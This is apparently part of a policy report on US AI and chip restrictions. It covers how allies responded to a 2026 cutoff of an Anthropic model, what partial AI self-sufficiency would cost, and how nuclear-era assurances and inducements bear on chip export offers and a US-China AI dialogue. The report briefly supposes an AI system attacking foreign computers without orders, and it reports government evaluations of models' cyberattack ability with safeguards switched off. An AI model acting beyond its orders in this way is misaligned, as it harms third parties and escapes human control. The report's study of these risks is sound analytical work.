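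One official document that does cite the shutdown is a letter to Virkkunen from Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, who suggested bringing Anthropic's headquarters to Europe. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* considers the idea unrealistic and notes that the letter asks only for a review. More practically, the Commission negotiated with the White House to get access back (The Next Web, 2026), though this meant still relying on the same supplier.

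Some European decisions brought the two sides closer. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) reports that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Governments prepare such agreements over months, so they may have just gone ahead with existing plans despite the order. That would still be evidence that the order did limited damage.

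Companies have been even slower to leave. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes researchers and analysts who find that most European businesses put performance and speed ahead of national control. It cites the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, which both signed cloud deals with Google in May. Those deals predate the order, so they show how attractive American services were before it. CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, but confirming this would require sales figures from before and after June.

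In Britain, most of the spending was also already under way. A January 2025 plan led to a £2 billion programme to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. The government set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, which began its £500 million investment phase in April 2026. A £1.1 billion hardware plan came out in June 2026, but officials can't have designed a £750 million supercomputer in response to a letter from that month.

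Since 2025, India had been supporting Sarvam, a developer that trains models on Indian languages. South Korea chose five teams to build national models in August 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan as investing in selected fallback systems while staying in global supply chains. All three countries therefore had reasons before June 2026 to build their own AI.

The short shutdown gave allies little time to do anything drastic. A week into it, AI Frontiers argued that Europe had lost little, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and few public services depended on the newest models. In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Théodore Christakis also warned against reading the order as a weapon aimed at allies. But allies have to consider what the government that issued the order could do next time, and in November its rule on rented chips hit two cooperative countries, Malaysia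 and Singapore.

### What partial self-sufficiency would cost

Woodward and Rogoyski think dependent countries should prepare for another cutoff without trying to match American models. They first argue that if the best models help cyberattackers, defenders need comparable ones, and a country that loses access will face stronger attacks with weaker tools. They expect repeated coercion to drive allies away faster.

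Almost none of these countries can train a leading model. The cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, while Britain's best public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts.

Staying somewhat behind the leaders takes much less compute than keeping up with them. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. A country with an eighth of the leaders' compute could then train models roughly as capable as the leaders' were two years earlier, if it also had the engineers and the data.

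Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries do less than that. They suggest building domestic data centres that can run existing models for government, power grids and other essential services, which would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more, and a team able to test models costs tens of millions a year. They also recommend that organisations have two independent suppliers for important work, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model in reserve.

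Even this leaves a lot of dependence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that replaces a rented American model with its own data centre full of Nvidia chips has moved its dependence from the model to the hardware. That is still an improvement, because chips already delivered keep working. But Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on basic cyber security almost certainly protects a poor country better than one spent on training models.

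Others propose investing in bargaining power. Judith Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, proposes a coalition of countries that each control part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML's machines and South Korea with memory chips. She also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI compute from 5% to 20% within five years by hosting American companies in return for guaranteed access. Washington would then have more to lose by issuing another order. But if the coalition withheld machines or memory, it would be retaliating against an ally, and American chipmakers would have the same reason to look for substitutes that Chinese chipmakers have now.

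### Chinese open-weight models as a reserve

The cheapest way to prepare for losing access to an American model is to have a free Chinese one available. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government institutes compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

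| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser flaws it could exploit to run any code on the victim's machine | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to see their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

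These results support the security case for restricting the best closed models, because in July 2026 attackers could not download the models with the most dangerous skills. They also suggest that the closed models' lead may be brief, since Kimi K3 completed one full attack, the first by an open-weight model. That lead matters less to an ally that needs a model in reserve, because much defensive work, such as reading logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't require the best model.

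At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so just holding them would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 processors. At $30,000 each, those would cost about $1.9 million, which a ministry or a large bank could afford but a small hospital could not.

Relying on Chinese models also has political risks. Beijing could stop its developers from publishing their best work, and in July Washington was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued publicly for keeping open-weight models available, saying defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models compete with open-weight ones, were arguing the opposite in Washington. If the United States restricted Chinese models and asked its allies to do the same, an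 ally it had already cut off from American models could lose the Chinese alternative too.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and have enough machines to run them. A country that does so can keep using the model whatever the US or Chinese government decides, although its copy will fall further behind with each new release.

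## Assurances and inducements offered with restrictions, 1968 to 2026

Before deciding whether to resist, the target of a restriction guesses what the restricting state will do next, much as an ally that keeps a Chinese model in reserve is guessing what Washington will do. If the target expects further restrictions whatever it does, it gains nothing by complying. The restricting state can try to change this by assuring the target that compliance will prevent further restrictions. It can also offer an inducement, which is something the target wants and would get only by complying. Governments have offered both in return for nuclear restraint since the 1960s, and some researchers want to do the same with AI.

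### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their civil nuclear plants. In return, states with the equipment and knowledge promised to help them use nuclear energy peacefully. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

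Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Any member can leave on three months' notice, but a ratified treaty usually outlasts the government that signed it. Members also gained some confidence that their neighbours were giving up nuclear weapons. That assurance probably mattered more to many of them than help with nuclear power, since most never built a power reactor.

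Both sides have broken or strained the bargain. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while members of the treaty. The nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads, and suppliers have refused to sell enrichment technology even to members that followed the rules. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at the urging of the United States, let India buy reactors and fuel although India had tested bombs and never signed the treaty. India thus received much of what other states had been promised in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

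The treaty's wide membership doesn't prove that the offer caused the restraint. States that did not want a bomb lost little by signing, and the benefits may have persuaded few of those that did. Cases in which the target had a programme to give up are more informative.

### Libya and Iran

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Cebul and colleagues report that he had repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. American and British teams removed his centrifuge equipment, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising. The United States and its allies bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

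Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" went back on its assurances. The bombing had nothing to do with Libya's old weapons programmes, and a different president ordered it. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm may not care about either fact. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless. North Korea had already tested two bombs, so the statement is better evidence of how it justified its weapons than of why it built them.

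In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted intrusive inspections. The other parties lifted the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear program. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months before the agreement.

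President Obama did not submit the nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups.

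| | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| What it gave up | Its whole programme, which was far from producing a bomb | Most of its uranium and centrifuges, but not its engineers or all its plants |
| What it got | Relief from most sanctions and full diplomatic relations | Relief from nuclear sanctions and much higher oil sales |
| How long the United States kept its side | About seven years, on the view that it broke its word in 2011 | A little over two years after sanctions relief began |
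| What it could do afterwards | Very little | Enrich again |

Iran kept to the 2015 nuclear deal's limits while it was benefiting from the deal and for about a year after Trump withdrew. It then exceeded them in steps and reached 60% enrichment in 2021. This is what one would expect if a target resists less when it benefits from complying, though one case can't prove it, and Iran might have expanded enrichment anyway once the limits expired.

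A later target could learn from Libya not to surrender everything first, because it would then have no way to punish a broken promise. Iran's experience suggests that a target should collect its benefits early and rely on a president's commitment only while that president is in office. When diplomats tried to revive the nuclear agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, and the Biden administration said it could not give one.

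These lessons make future bargains harder. A target that has learned them will offer only concessions it can reverse, which are worth less to the restricting state. Making reversible concessions didn't protect Iran either, since Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal anyway and American aircraft bombed its enrichment plants in 2025. Iranians who want a bomb can point to North Korea, which has one and hasn't been attacked.

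### Why a powerful state's promises are hard to believe

Cebul and colleagues start from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "one more step and I shoot" gives the other person a choice only if stopping means not being shot.

Suppose the target would lose 10 units if punished and 4 if it complied. It complies if doing so reduces its expected loss from punishment by more than 4.

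| Invented case | Chance of punishment if it resists | Chance of punishment if it complies | Expected punishment avoided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak restricting state | 30% | 5% | 2.5 | Resists |
| Strong restricting state | 80% | 20% | 6 | Complies |
| Dominant restricting state | 95% | 60% | 3.5 | Resists |

The dominant state's threat is the most believable, but it still fails because the target expects to suffer even if it complies. An inducement could change the result. If the dominant state offers something worth 2 and the target thinks it has a 50% chance of getting it, the expected value of compliance rises from 3.5 to 4.5 and the target complies. If the target puts the chance at 20%, the value rises only to 3.9 and the target still resists.

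Cebul and colleagues argue that a state's power makes it more likely to punish a target both if the target defies its demands and if it complies. A state that would probably win a later fight has less reason to stop after one concession. They cite the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another American attack whether or not it met their demands. A powerful state can offset this with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving compliant targets alone.

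They tested the argument in March 2018 on a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined advising the US president in 2025, when China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu or Senkaku islands, which Japan administers. China threatened to pressure American forces if the president refused and promised peaceful relations if he agreed. The researchers randomly varied two facts: which country had military superiority in the area, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed for more. The table gives the average effects, controlling for age, party and other characteristics.

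| Fact in the scenario | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China had military superiority | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China had kept its agreement with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Power made the assurance less believable, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so respondents became more willing to give in overall. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that power makes coercion fail. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that extra power might backfire for a state whose threats people already believe. The United States may well be such a state.

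A record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist and did not weaken the threat. The effect on willingness to resist was about 50% larger in Cebul and colleagues' separate analysis of 296 respondents over 40 with degrees, a rough stand-in for officials. The effects were still modest. By itself, China's record with Vietnam explained only about 2% of the variation in how far people believed China's assurance.

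The respondents were Americans judging a Chinese promise about islands. The results may not apply to Chinese officials judging American promises about chips, because the country, the kind of decision-maker and the subject of the dispute are all different. Respondents also learned of only one earlier agreement. The results make it plausible that Beijing pays attention to how Washington treats other governments, including Iran's, but they don't measure how much.

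### Offers that could accompany AI restrictions

Chip controls usually come without a demand, so China can't end them by complying. *Chips for Peace*, by O'Keefe (2024), would tie access to conduct. It is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States promised to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology. According to Hatz, participating states would commit to regulating their most capable AI, sharing its benefits widely and jointly keeping essential inputs from states that stayed out. Hatz also describes "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules for its use and ways to share its benefits.

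Governments have made two other offers. President Trump has suggested selling China older chips after a delay, and the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks. The table's entries on cheating and durability are judgements, because the first two offers are only proposals and the others are very new.

| Offer | What the target gets | What it gives up | Who could cheat | After a change of government |
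|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | A share of AI's benefits, and probably chips | Freedom to develop the most capable AI without safety rules | Members that train models in secret or resell chips; leaders that share little | Weak unless members pass laws |
| NPT+ | Some advanced AI and a share of the benefits | Uses of AI that the rules forbid | Any member that breaks the rules in secret; suppliers that withhold benefits | Strongest if legislatures ratify a treaty |
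| Older chips after a delay | Chips a few years behind the best | Nothing so far | Washington, by changing what counts as old; buyers, by supplying the military | Weak, because sales would begin around the end of Trump's term |
| US-China dialogue | Warnings and advice on testing | Some secrecy | Either side, by hiding an incident | Weak, because it depends on the two leaders |

O'Keefe addresses his plan to the United States and its democratic allies. The plan would induce China to cooperate only if China could join on terms it might accept. Otherwise, Beijing would see it as the existing controls enforced by more countries. Hatz notes that critics expect such clubs to deepen the divide between advanced states and the rest, as critics have long said of the nuclear treaty.

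The form of the shared benefit also affects who has to trust whom. CNAS (2025) wants the US government to help partner countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own leading-edge computing. A supplier can switch off an application the same day, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed, so the partner carries the risk of a broken promise. Chips keep working whatever happens, so providing them instead shifts the risk to the supplier. CNAS also supports a compromise, secured data centres in the Gulf, where the partner hosts the machines under safeguards meant to stop it from overtaking the United States in compute.

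In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment made a related proposal to keep different levels of chip access for different countries, but treat India, Israel and Poland better and use chips to win deals with countries that might lean towards either the United States or China. Such deals are easier than one with China, because a friendly government has less reason to fear that compliance will bring further demands.

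### Trump's older chips

On his November 2026 trip to Shenzhen, Trump said that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips "in two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* points out that his term ends in January 2029, so most of the time between those two dates would fall under a successor who has promised nothing. Congress was also negotiating over the AI Overwatch Act, whose sponsors want to stop Blackwell sales to China, so a later president might be unable to allow them.

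On 20 November Trump said, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* reports that he justified selling some by saying China would otherwise make its own, and that officials had not defined "older". On 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026), he said that two better chips were coming and that China should not get the technology. These statements don't necessarily conflict, but a Chinese company could not plan a data centre based on them.

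The offer may also come when China needs it less. ПРАЙМ's *Трамп допустил продажу Китаю чипов Nvidia Blackwell после их устареения* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that China would have its own version of Blackwell by then, as it already has of the H200. He overstated China's progress on the H200, which still calculates faster than Huawei's chips. But if Epoch AI's forecast is right, Huawei's chips may be close to an early Blackwell by the time of any sale. Huawei will probably still be making few chips, so imports could add a great deal to China's total even if they were no better than Chinese chips.

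A buyer can also partly offset a delay by buying more chips. If the best chips became 40% faster every year, a chip three years behind would run at a little over a third of the leading speed. A buyer with enough money and electricity could compensate with about 2.7 times as many chips. Delayed sales would reliably limit China's compute only if Washington restricted the number of chips sold as well as their age.

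### The US-China AI dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

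A warning channel could help if an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders and the victim suspected a government. Both sides would benefit, so neither would need to trust the other much. Testing methods are harder to share. Hatz cites a historical study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology needed a lot of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid could likewise show the other side how to attack one.

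After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He applied this to "any military decisions" in one sentence and only to launching a "major military operation" in another, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The narrower version would not cover the choice of individual targets. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency described Xi as calling more generally for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the promise will work. An outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's advice or simply approved it.

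The dialogue gives China no assurance about chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that after the summit Bessent expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports. Washington had issued its rule on rented chips six days after his speech on cooperation. The timing may show, as Bessent maintains, that the two countries can discuss accidents while they compete, but it also gives Beijing little reason to think that cooperating on safety will ease restrictions.

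### Whether inducements arm the rival

Critics of inducements can cite good examples from civil nuclear assistance. Under programmes like Atoms for Peace, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that states receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

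Chips make this problem worse because one cluster can switch within a day from training a model for hospitals to training one for an army. The Institute for Progress's estimates for the H200 suggest that unlimited sales would remove much of the American lead in new compute.

Inducements can also reward defiance, which could lead other governments to conclude that becoming a threat is the way to get help. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the United States promised it two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year if it froze its plutonium production. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the agreement collapsed.

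Defenders of inducements argue that a bad bargain can still be better than none. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea produced no plutonium at its main nuclear site for eight years. It restarted production after the agreement collapsed and tested a bomb in 2006. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civil nuclear programmes also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. The restricting state can choose inducements that strengthen a rival less, such as lower tariffs or monitored access to rented compute, and deliver them in stages.

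This reply is convincing for tariffs and medical software but much less so for large sales of advanced chips. Washington can't take the chips back if China breaks its side of a bargain. Trump's suggestion doesn't even require China to do anything in return.

### What policy reversals did to American promises

Since early 2025, the United States has banned H20 sales to China and then allowed them again, issued the affiliates rule and then suspended it, and licensed H200 sales and then restricted access to rented chips. Whether they helped or hurt China, all of these changes make an American promise about the next three years harder to believe. The United States also weakened its threats when it retreated after China withheld magnets, because the retreat gave China a reason to answer the next restriction with pressure.

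Chinese behaviour since then is consistent with a loss of trust. The Straits Times quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the H200, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China because of Beijing's import limits. But Beijing would have reason to protect Huawei even if its American supplier were reliable. It also reportedly requires chipmakers to buy half their new equipment from domestic suppliers. That rule affects Dutch and Japanese suppliers as well as American ones, which suggests industrial policy explains much of the refusal.

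The claim that the reversals themselves turned China away from American chips is therefore conjecture. A better test would be to offer a long-term supply contract with compensation for any cutoff. If Chinese companies still refused to buy, or Beijing still blocked them, distrust would be an unlikely explanation.

Such a contract would need backing that outlasts one president. Cebul and colleagues point out that a leader, as well as a state, can have a reputation, and they cite Trump's reputation for volatility as an example. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Congress could make an offer to China more durable by writing it into law, but the chip law it was negotiating in late 2026 would have restricted sales.
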